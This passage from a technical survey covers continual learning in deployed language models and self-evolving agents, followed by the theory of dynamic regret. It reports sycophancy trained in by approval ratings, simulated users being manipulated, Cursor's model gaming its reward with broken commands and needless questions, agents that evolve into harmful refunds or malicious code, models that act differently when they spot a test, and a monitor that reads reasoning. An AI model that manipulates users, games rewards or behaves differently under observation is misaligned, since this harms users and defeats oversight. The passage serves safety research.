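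The other safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked reliably. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

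The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would in a real product. No real person gave feedback, and some settings were artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that a few real users who reward harmful answers would be enough to produce such manipulation. They also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

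Some users may reward or teach harmful behaviour on purpose. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day after it posted racist and sexist messages. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not name, and said that it had expected Tay to improve through interaction. According to Tay's website, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, she would get smarter the more people chatted with her. Microsoft also said, according to Ingram (2016), "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." None of these statements explains how Tay learned, or whether users' messages changed its parameters while it was online. Many of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat after them, which requires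 no learning. Others were Tay's own replies, and their cause can only be guessed. Tay is therefore weak evidence about online learning, although writers often cite it as a chatbot that its users retrained.

### Was this a failure to track?

GPT-4o tracked well by the measure OpenAI was using. The company changed the reward, which moved θ*, and training moved θ toward the new value. The new reward favored responses that users liked, and users approved of the result. On this view, training worked properly but followed the wrong signal, and so reached an unsafe solution in the April model.

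Alternatively, approval may once have been a fair guide to what was good for users and later become a worse one. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. In May it added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A thumbs-up for working code is good evidence that the code helped, but for advice to leave a spouse it shows only that the user liked hearing it. If use shifts from coding to personal advice, the same reward becomes more dangerous even if nobody changes it.

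Both explanations fit one inequality. Write θ*_A for the setting that wins the most approval and θ*_B for the one that does users the most good. Then

distance from θ to θ*_B ≤ distance from θ to θ*_A + distance from θ*_A to θ*_B.

Better tracking of approval reduces only the first distance on the right. The second distance was large from the start if the signal was always wrong, and it grew if the signal went out of date. A faster learner would not have reduced it in either case, because even a perfect learner would have ended up at θ*_A, with the whole second distance remaining.

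The timing suggests that the approval signal was wrong from the start. Some testers sensed a problem before the launch, and OpenAI saw it within days, too soon for the update to have changed people's habits. With simulated users, the model also became manipulative even though their way of giving feedback stayed fixed and most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so users don't have to change for this to happen.

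Drift better explains why the flattery was so risky. The change in use that OpenAI described was mostly external. The chatbot may also have caused some of it, as in performative prediction, if an agreeable chatbot attracts more requests for personal advice. Users of HH did return more often, but OpenAI withdrew the update before any lasting effect could be seen.

Distinguishing between the explanations would require months of data on the same users, comparing their ratings at the time with a later judgement of whether the advice had helped. A correlation that was weak throughout would suggest a bad signal, while one that weakened over time would suggest drift. OpenAI has published no such comparison. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which should help when people come to regret advice they first liked, but not when they have come to depend on the chatbot and remain satisfied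 with it.

### Checks before an update

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. Unlike an adjusted weight, a blocking condition applies however much users approve. In the candle example, requiring every answer to score at least 7.5 on the primary signal would exclude both flattering answers, but the rule would still depend on the accuracy of that signal.

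A year later, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) described a broader check called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the model's last reply from each and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour, and an audit looks for new ones. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on live conversations to see how accurate the simulation's forecast was.

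OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, using only those of users who allowed it, with identifying details removed. Across several releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The audit would also have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1, which used a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. A model may behave better when it detects a test than it would with users, but replayed conversations are hard to distinguish from live ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of live conversations and nearly all conventional tests.

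The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed results. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. For the kinds that changed most, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Two of the paper's authors, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, led the 2024 experiment on simulated users.

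Sycophancy is not one of the 20 categories. The two nearest are emotional reliance, meaning that the model encourages harmful dependence, and mental health, meaning that it reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. For both, the previous model's rate was a better guide than the forecast:

| Replies per 100,000 | Previous model | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
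| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The paper traces its largest errors mainly to differences between the test software and the live product, which engineers can fix. Emotional reliance may also be harder to forecast because each replay adds only one new reply to a conversation that the older model helped to shape. A user who has spent an hour with a more flattering model might write something quite different. In preliminary experiments, longer replays did not improve the forecasts much, but they would need realistic simulated users to capture this effect.

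Deployment Simulation would probably have exposed the flattery of April 2025, which was common and visible in single replies, if someone had told the graders to look for it. It can't detect problems that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so a model that manipulates only a very small group of users might pass. For this reason, OpenAI still runs adversarial tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Outside auditors don't have access to private conversations, but they can replay a public collection called WildChat. Forecasts from WildChat are off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data.

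Some developers update their models much more often than OpenAI did in 2025. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, said in 2026 that it retrains its model on users' reactions in cycles of about five hours and evaluates each new version before deploying it. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. An edit that stays in the code is a better sign of lasting benefit than a thumbs-up, but the model still found ways to exploit the reward. According to a summary by daily.dev, it learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Developers can catch faults like these within a five-hour cycle because they show up in the logs, but that is too little time to find out whether an update harms users over weeks or months.

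## Agents that keep training on their own experience

At Cursor, developers decide what the model learns from and test every version before they release it. A self-evolving agent does much of this work itself. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by acting, for example by running code or answering customers. It evolves when the results of its tasks change the model's weights, its memory of earlier tasks, its tools, or its workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls it goes through). In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested all four kinds of update and found safety problems in each. They call updates misevolution when they lead an agent to harmful behaviour its designers did not intend.

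Only the first route changes θ. The other three change the model's input text, the programs it can run or how its answers are combined.

### Self-training

Absolute Zero is a self-training method in which one model generates coding problems and solves them, using no outside data. A Python interpreter checks the solutions. The model earns rewards for correct answers and for generating problems it can learn from. Shao and colleagues compared models of 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after this training, and every one gave fewer safe answers afterwards.

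They also tracked the decline over 200 steps of self-training in two 7-billion-parameter models, one general and one specialised in code. Every 10 steps they tested each model on HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. The smoothed share of safe answers fell gradually in both models, even though the self-generated problems contained nothing openly harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its starting level.

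SEAgent learns to operate a computer by setting itself harder tasks where it has recently failed. After this self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

### Memories of success

For the memory test, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model with 480 billion parameters. The agent worked through 50 real software problems in three rounds and condensed its attempts into written strategies. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and its rate of harmful success rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In numbers of requests:

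| Prompt | Refused | Harmful success | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 159 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory | 87 | 33 | 40 |
| Memory, with a caution | 107 | 21 | 32 |

The agent was told that the memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. This caution undid less than half of the damage.

Without memory, the agent's standing instructions were a single sentence calling it a helpful coding assistant. With memory, the instructions also encouraged it to learn from earlier successes, and the strategies were placed before the request. No run used an equally long text on another subject, so the effect may come partly from a long prompt about completing coding tasks, regardless of what the agent had experienced.

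A second experiment let an agent form its own habits. A language model acted as a customer-service agent and served simulated customers for 100 rounds. In each round, the agent saw a request, the past success rate of each available action, and examples of earlier successes and failures. It chose an action, received a satisfaction score, and stored the result. Every 10 rounds, the researchers checked it on 10 test requests.

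The agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it favoured refunds, even for customers who had not asked for one. As with the chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, approval was used as the measure of good service, but this agent's weights did not change.

An agent that chooses actions by their success rate can make such a jump after a single trial. Suppose explanations have satisfied 40 customers out of 50, and the agent has never tried a refund. If it gives one refund and the customer is happy, refunds have a success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for explanations, so the agent will switch to refunds. The ratings will then keep supporting that choice, because they come only from customers and not from the shop, which pays for the refunds.

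To test more models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included records of three past successes and three failures that made a harmful choice look effective. In one, a medical agent whose records made reassurance look effective advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made harmful choices in more than 60 per cent of cases. Adding a caution like the one above lowered the average rate across models from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

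Without memory, the rate was zero for every model. This control is weaker than it looks because the judging model was asked whether memory had led the assistant to an inappropriate decision. If it was asked the same question about the runs without memory, it could only answer no. The handwritten cases also show only how models respond to misleading records. Only the refund experiment shows an agent producing such a record, and it followed a single agent.

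### Three attempts instead of one

Workflow changes can reduce safety without any misleading record. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for the workflow that scored best on ordinary coding problems. After 20 rounds, the workflow had changed from giving a single answer to making three attempts and combining them. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the rate of harmful success rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful.

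Simple probability could explain most of this fall. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3 per cent of the time, and the system always chooses code over a refusal, it refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens 4.8 per cent of the time. Attempts at the same request are rarely independent, so other changes probably also contributed. Adding a safety reminder to the combining step raised refusals only to 13.1 per cent.

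Tools carry different risks. Agents built on eight leading models wrote and reused tools in ways that created security holes in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. When agents considered adopting public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, even the best agent refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. Explicitly telling that agent to check for danger raised its refusal rate to 69 per cent. This last test measures how well models inspect code more than how agents change over time, since a new agent would have the same weakness.

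### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Training on a new task changes parameters that the model also uses for other things, including refusing. If the objective covers only the new task, nothing in it protects those other uses. Two parameters are enough to show the effect. Suppose refusals depend on θ₁ alone, with a safety loss of ½θ₁², and the new task has the loss

½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)².

Both parameters start at zero, where the safety loss is zero. The task loss has the same gradient for both, so gradient descent moves them equally and stops at θ₁ = θ₂ = ½, where the task loss is zero and the safety loss is ⅛. Setting θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1 would have solved the task equally well and kept the safety loss at zero, but the task loss does not distinguish between the two solutions. Nothing pulls θ₁ back to zero afterwards. The gains in Rohrs's counterexample could drift for the same reason, along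 a line on which the output stayed almost correct.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that we can't expect such collisions to be rare in practice, even in models with billions of parameters. The paper includes a theorem that they would be rare if updates were random. If safety depends on d directions out of n, a random update has only about d/n of its squared length in them. But real updates are not random, and the curvature of the loss can change during training.

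Researchers disagree about which updates damage safety. A common explanation is that the damage comes from a few training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that such examples are sufficient to break safety but not necessary. In its account, the model still represents a request as harmful internally, but fine-tuning disrupts the link from that representation to a refusal. Refusals may also be easy to lose because safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, according to research cited in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026).

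There is also evidence that the damage is avoidable. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Models trained this way kept or improved their scores on five safety tests. The paper's theorem applies to the ideal result of training with a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the starting model. The change in the safety rate is then at most

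|Cov(s, e^(g/τ))| / E[e^(g/τ)],

where s is the chance that a given way of answering is safe, g is its chance of earning the reward, and the starting model supplies the averages. If s and g are independent, safety does not change. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90 per cent of the time. If neither refusing nor complying earns a reward, it should go on doing so. If complying earned a reward of 1 and τ were 0.5, it would comply 45 per cent of the time instead of 10.

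The theorem leaves out the collision in the two-parameter example because it treats the answers to each prompt as separately adjustable. In a real model, an update for a mathematics problem also changes the parameters behind every other answer. Safety declined in Absolute Zero, even though its rewards are also verifiable. Cho and colleagues used a fixed set of school mathematics problems for the models they trained themselves and stopped training early, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters.

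### Fine-tuning on one field after another

Developers who adapt a model to medicine may later adapt it to law and then to programming. Two studies from April 2026 measured what happens to safety along such a sequence:

| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | safety score, higher is better | 91.4 | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | safety score | 88.7 | 39.2 | 82.6 |
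| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | harmful requests that succeed, lower is better | 2.1% | 36.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | harmful requests that succeed | 3.2% | 44.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | harmful requests that succeed | not reported | 16.6% | 6.0% |

The first two rows come from Guo and colleagues, who trained models on 5,000 examples each of medicine, law and code. Their safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The Llama model's score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code. All six orderings of the fields ended between 40.5 and 44.9, so the loss did not depend on one especially harmful subject. After further training on finance and science, the score was 24.9.

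Their remedy, SafeAnchor, applies to a real model the kind of fix that would have kept θ₁ at zero in the example. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in parameter space that most affect safe answers, then removes most of each task update's movement along them. It also penalises changes to the model's answers on those examples. After training on each field, it tests the model's safety and briefly retrains it on safety if refusals have dropped by more than 5 per cent. Performance on the three fields was nearly as good as with ordinary fine-tuning, at 61.4 against 62.7.

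Most of the improvement came from removing movement along the safety directions from the training updates. The final score was 44.2 when these directions were identified but not protected, and 79.6 with strict protection. About eight directions per layer, out of some 130,000 adjustable ones, accounted for 90 per cent of the measured sensitivity. A random update would have almost no movement along so few directions, so removing that movement should have made little difference. The large gain suggests that training on medicine, law and code moves the model along the safety directions far more than chance would predict.

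SafeAnchor slows the loss but doesn't stop it. The Llama model still lost about two points per field and fell to 81.6 after five. That may be acceptable for a model that developers adapt a few times, but an agent that retrains every day would repeat the loss many times. Guo and colleagues also warn that a long sequence of adaptations could use up the directions left free for learning.

The starting score of 91.4 is hard to compare with other work. It requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, even with perfect marks for refusals and bias. The newer models in the other study scored between about 38 and 50 on the same truthfulness test after fine-tuning. The two groups may have marked the test differently. Comparing methods within each study is more informative than the absolute scores.

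In that other study, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The figures in the table are averages of the results after each of the four stages. The remedy changes the data but not the update rule. Within each batch, it discards examples with unusually high or low loss, measures the gradient of each remaining example, and keeps the 20 per cent of the batch closest to the median.

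The examples with the largest gradients were often questions that called for a very short answer, though a chat model would normally write several sentences. Training on them moved the models back towards their state before safety training, and Bach and colleagues suggest that these examples reverse changes safety training had made. Capping the size of the gradients helped much less, and 31.2 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded on Qwen2.5. Training on a random fifth of the data gave 31.1 per cent, so using less data explains only a small part of the gain.

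This remedy needs no safety examples, but it increases computation by 51 per cent. On average, it left task performance about the same on the two Qwen models and Llama. Llama's safety results varied widely between stages, averaging 18.3 with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients instead made all three models even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

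The studies got different results for an older remedy, O-LoRA, which gives each new task its own set of directions. In Guo's test it scored 48.7, barely better than ordinary fine-tuning, while in Bach's it came close to the new method on two of the three models. Neither remedy has been shown to work on models outside the range of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### Models that had safety training to lose

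The Absolute Zero models that Shao and colleagues tested started as base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. A fall in their safe answers is therefore weak evidence about whether self-training erodes deliberate safety training.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) answer this objection by starting from instruction-tuned models, which refused 96 to 99 per cent of 520 harmful requests. They applied Absolute Zero and a second self-training method, EVOL-RL, for 500 steps. Under EVOL-RL, refusals fell from 99.0 to 69.9 per cent for a Qwen model, from 98.7 to 75.4 for Gemma and from 96.2 to 72.1 for Llama. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

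They also identified a small set of internal features, under 2 per cent of the total, that contribute to refusals. Switching these off in one model cut its refusals from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent, while switching off random features had no consistent effect. Penalising changes to the features during self-training kept refusals above 95 per cent with about the same gain in ability. However, the Llama model could refuse nearly 18 per cent of harmless requests at the setting they recommend for it. The main tests used models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and a further check used one of 9 billion.

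The refusal rate is also only a proxy for harm. In the coding agent's memory test, refusals fell by 72 while harmful successes rose by 32, so the refusal rate alone would overstate the damage. It can also understate the damage, because an assistant that refuses every request for malware may still send a user's medical details to an employer while arranging a meeting.

### Newer models and ordinary tasks

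*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this second kind of harm in September 2026 with three newer models: GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. Each worked as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, finances, health records and calendar. During five ordinary tasks, the assistant could revise its instructions, memory handling or tools, but its weights stayed fixed throughout the experiment. The researchers then froze the assistant and gave five more tasks to it and to an otherwise identical assistant that had never updated itself.

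| | Non-evolving | Self-evolving |
|---|---|---|
| Final tests: tasks completed | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Final tests: safety failures | 0% | 43.9% |
| All 3,435 task versions tried: safety failures | 24.3% | 32.2% |

An automated search rewrote the tasks to find cases where the evolved assistant failed and the other one did not, so the figures of zero and 43.9 per cent do not estimate how often such failures occur. The last row is a better guide because it includes the versions that the search rejected, though the search influenced those too. On that evidence, self-evolution added about 8 percentage points to a failure rate that was already high.

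The failures typically began as useful shortcuts. One assistant wrote a tool in which hiding private details was optional instead of automatic. Others turned a rule that suited one task into a rule for all tasks. In the final tests, GPT 5.6 Luna failed least often, at 30 per cent, and Kimi K2.5 most often, at 61 per cent. Kimi K2.5 also judged every model.

Newer models are therefore still vulnerable. Das and colleagues also found that monitoring Kimi K2.5's written reasoning is a partial safeguard. A monitor that read this reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked worst for faulty tools, because the reasoning can look harmless even when the tool's code contains a fault.

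### Agents already in use

Changes outside the weights are the more immediate concern. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues, describes the parameters of deployed language models as still largely static, though Cursor's five-hour cycle is a partial exception. Memory and skills do change during use. For example, Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, has a built-in function that reviews its work and saves reusable procedures. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Hermes and three other available agents on sequences of tasks, some of them deliberately malicious. They found that unsafe procedures saved during a sequence could cause harm in later, harmless tasks. All of the harm in these studies occurred in tests, so they don't show how often such agents harm real users.

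Deleting a memory may not fully repair an agent. If the model's weights haven't changed, deletion removes the memory's direct effect, just as restoring a saved copy undoes self-training. But the agent may have used that memory to write a rule, a tool or a message to another agent, and those remain. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether anyone can trace and remove them, or whether a repaired agent stays safe once it starts updating itself again.

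## Regret bounds when the losses change from round to round

The earlier bounds on tracking error assumed a strongly convex loss whose minimum moves only a limited distance per step. Researchers in online convex optimization have proved guarantees that need no such model of the drift. The losses may come from any source and in any order, as long as each is convex and has a bounded slope. The guarantees bound the learner's total loss relative to that of some other sequence of settings.

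Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, show that static regret can be misleading even when the best setting moves only once. In their example, the setting θ lies between −1 and 2. The loss is θ² in the first half of the rounds and θ² − 2θ in the second, so the best setting moves from 0 to 1. The best fixed setting is ½, which loses ¼ more than the current best in every round. A learner that stays at ½ has zero static regret, but over 10,000 rounds it loses 2,500 more than a learner that moves from 0 to 1 when the loss changes. Moving one round late adds only 1 to the second learner's total loss.

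Dynamic regret reveals the difference. For any sequence of permitted settings u_1, …, u_T,

dynamic regret = Σ f_t(θ_t) − Σ f_t(u_t).

The path length of that sequence is the total distance it moves,

P_T = Σ ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖,

which is 1 for the sequence that moves from 0 to 1.

Comparing the learner with the best setting for each round can be too demanding. Suppose the readings are +1 or −1 at random, and the loss is the squared distance from the reading. The best setting for each round is the reading itself, which no learner can predict, and P_T is about T. If the comparison sequence instead stays at the true average of zero, P_T is 0 and a learner can do well. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, therefore prefer bounds that hold for all comparison sequences at once.

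### A bound for gradient descent

Let G be the largest possible gradient and D the largest distance between two permitted settings. If an update would leave the permitted range, the learner moves to the nearest point inside it. The bound then takes three steps:

1. A convex loss never lies below its tangent. The loss at θ_t therefore exceeds the loss at u_t by at most g_t·(θ_t − u_t), where g_t is the gradient at θ_t.
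2. The update subtracts ηg_t from θ_t, which changes its squared distance from u_t by −2ηg_t·(θ_t − u_t) + η²‖g_t‖². The excess loss in that round is therefore at most the fall in squared distance divided by 2η, plus ηG²/2.
3. If u never moved, these falls could add up to at most D². When u moves a distance m, the squared distance rises by at most 2Dm, so the falls can add up to at most D² + 2DP_T.

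Adding up the rounds gives

dynamic regret ≤ (D² + 2DP_T)/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With D and G fixed, this is of the order of (1 + P_T)/η + ηT. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced the idea. As with noise and lag, a larger η reduces the first term and increases the second. The best choice is η = √((D² + 2DP_T)/(G²T)), which limits the regret to G√(T(D² + 2DP_T)), or √(T(1 + P_T)) up to constants.

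For T = 10,000 and P_T = 100, √(T(1 + P_T)) is about 1,005, or 0.1 per round. With D = G = 1, the full bound is 0.14 per round. A comparison sequence with this P_T could cross the whole permitted range 100 times. If the sequence keeps moving 0.01 per round, P_T grows in proportion to T and the bound stays near 0.14 per round, just as gradient descent keeps a constant lag behind a steadily moving target.

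Knowing the pattern of the drift can help a lot. When the best setting alternates between +1 and −1, P_T is about 2T, so the bound is useless. Zhang, Lu and Zhou also analyse learners that apply a known rule after each update, such as changing the sign of θ. Their bound then depends only on how far the best setting departs from the rule, which is zero in this example.

### Why no algorithm can avoid this

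A coin-toss example shows that the worst case is unavoidable. Suppose θ lies between −½ and ½, and a fair coin toss decides each round whether the loss is θ or −θ. No learner can predict the toss, so every learner has an expected loss of zero. After 100 rounds, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 8, so always choosing one end of the range would have given a total loss about 4 lower than the learner's expected total.

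Now divide 10,000 rounds into 100 such blocks. A comparison sequence that picks the better end for each block has a path length of at most 99, and beats any learner by about 400 on average. Zhang, Lu and Zhou use the same division into blocks to prove that, for any algorithm, some losses force a dynamic regret of at least

(G/2)√(TDP_T)

when P_T is at least D. For the numbers above this is 500, about a third of gradient descent's upper bound of 1,418. The minimax rate, meaning the best growth rate that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case, is therefore √(T(1 + P_T)). If P_T grows in proportion to T, the blocks keep the same length as T increases, and the average regret cannot vanish.

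Regret bounds can be tighter when the losses are smooth. For such losses, *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret* (2026) cites a bound of order √((1 + V + P_T)(1 + P_T)), where V measures how much the gradients vary between rounds. If V and P_T are both 10, this expression is about 15, compared with 332 for the general rate at T = 10,000.

### When nobody knows the path length

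The best η depends on P_T, which is unknown in advance. Zhang, Lu and Zhou's method, Ader, runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes, each double the last. For T = 10,000 it needs eight copies, whose step sizes run from 0.019 to 2.4 when D = G = 1. Ader uses a weighted average of the copies' settings. After each round it multiplies each copy's weight by e^(−0.028 × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

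The table gives the guaranteed average regret per round for T = 10,000 and D = G = 1:

| P_T | Gradient descent, best η for this P_T | Gradient descent, η = 0.01 | Ader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.11 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

No learner can lose more than 1 per round relative to the comparison here, so values above 1 guarantee nothing. The step size of 0.01 is ideal for a fixed comparison but has no useful guarantee at P_T = 100. Ader's guarantee is at most four times the ideal guarantee in every row. A second version of Ader needs only one gradient per round, shared by all its copies. According to *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026), a small change to Ader also preserves the bound when every move is penalized.

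Ader's weights change slowly. If one copy loses 0.1 more per round than another, its relative weight falls by only a quarter after 100 rounds, though by 94 per cent after 1,000. This is a disadvantage if calm periods alternate with bursts of drift. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) instead starts copies at different times and runs them for intervals of different lengths, with step sizes suited to those lengths. The method's static regret over any interval of τ rounds is at most of the order of √(τ log T), and its dynamic regret is nearly optimal.

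### Restarts and sliding windows

A learner can also cope with change by discarding old information. Besbes and colleagues take an algorithm with low static regret and restart it every B rounds. It may keep its latest setting, but its step sizes go back to their initial values, so it does not become too slow to adapt. They measure change by V_T, the sum over rounds of the largest change in loss at any setting, and prove that

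dynamic regret ≤ (T/B) × (static regret over B rounds) + 2BV_T,

with T/B rounded up. Short blocks spend too much time relearning, while long blocks combine losses that have little in common. If the static regret over B rounds is √B, then for T = 10,000 and V_T = 10 the bound is about 3,360 at B = 10, 2,380 at B = 40 and 8,500 at B = 400. The best B gives a regret of order V_T^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is the minimax rate for convex losses when the learner sees noisy gradients. Even with V_T = 1, this is 464 for T = 10,000, compared with √T = 100 in a stationary environment. Besbes and colleagues call the difference the price of non-stationarity.

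The path length P_T and V_T can differ greatly. If the loss alternates between 0.001θ and −0.001θ on the range from −½ to ½, the best setting crosses the whole range every round, so P_T is about 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. V_T is only about 10, because the learner's setting barely affects the loss.

The restart method needs a bound on V_T in advance to choose B. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, remove this need by fitting each new setting to a sliding window of the most recent data. A long window averages out noise but may include outdated data. Their method therefore compares each window's fit with the fit from every shorter window, using the shorter window's data. It rejects the longer window if its fit is worse by more than noise would explain, and uses the longest window that passes every test. Its regret is minimax-optimal up to logarithmic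 factors for the losses they study.

The method was tested on nurse staffing, using data on emergency department visits in New York City. Relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as using only the previous week's. The adaptive window cut costs by 3 to 64 per cent compared with the other methods tested. The main practical requirements are that the learner stores past data and can calculate how any setting would have performed on them.

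### Curved losses

Curvature improves the rate because a small error near the minimum adds very little loss. For strongly convex losses, the best rate is T^(1/3)P_T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. At T = 10,000 and P_T = 100, this is 464, about half the rate for general convex losses. The advantage disappears as P_T approaches T.

The original proofs of this rate were long and difficult. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) gives a simpler proof that starts from switching regret, which compares the learner with a sequence that stays constant except for a limited number of jumps. Existing algorithms for strongly convex losses have a switching regret of order log² T for each constant stretch.

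One could apply this result to a gradually moving comparison sequence by replacing the sequence with a staircase that stays within ε of it. The staircase needs about P_T/ε jumps, and each round's error adds loss in proportion to ε, so the total is P_T/ε + Tε, leaving out constants and logarithms. With T = 10,000 and P_T = 100, the total is lowest at ε = 0.1, where it equals 2,000. In general this method gives a rate of √(TP_T), which is too high.

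Wang, Yang and colleagues use a random staircase whose average position in each round is exactly u_t. With one parameter, rounding each u_t to the nearest point on a grid with spacing ε and a random starting point gives this property. The rounding errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, so their first-order effects cancel on average. Only a term proportional to ε² remains, and the total becomes P_T/ε + Tε². Choosing ε to minimize this total gives a bound of order T^(1/3)P_T^(2/3), or 464 in the example. The staircase is used only in the proof, and the learner runs a switching-regret algorithm on suitably modified losses.

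The proof also improves the bounds for exp-concave losses, a wider class that includes the squared and logistic losses of linear models. Earlier bounds for this class contained a factor of d^(10/3), where d is the number of parameters. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025) reduced this to d, though its general method requires a lot of computation. The new factor is d^(2/3). For ten parameters, the three factors are about 2,150, 10 and 4.6.

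### Seeing only the loss of the chosen setting

A lender learns whether the loans it made were repaid, but not what would have happened at other interest rates. Theorists call this bandit feedback. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) showed how to run gradient descent without seeing a gradient. With one parameter, the learner tosses a coin to choose between θ + h and θ − h. It divides the resulting loss by h, and changes the sign if it tried θ − h. On average, the result equals the slope between the two points. A small h brings this average close to the slope at θ but makes the individual estimates very noisy, so the learner needs more rounds.

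Liu, Baudry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization*, calculate what this costs when the losses change. The table ignores constants, logarithms and the number of parameters:

| Losses | What the learner sees | Order of dynamic regret | Per round, T = 10,000, P_T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | gradient | T^(1/3)P_T^(2/3) | 0.05 |
| Convex | gradient | √(T(1 + P_T)) | 0.10 |
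| Strongly convex or convex | loss of the chosen setting | T^(2/3)P_T^(1/3) | 0.22 |

For convex losses without strong curvature, the algorithm behind the last row takes too long to run when there are many parameters, and the faster alternative has a worse rate. Both need to know P_T to reach the rate shown. The theorems also assume all the losses are fixed before the learner starts, so they don't cover borrowers who respond to the lender's offers.

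### Losses that are not convex

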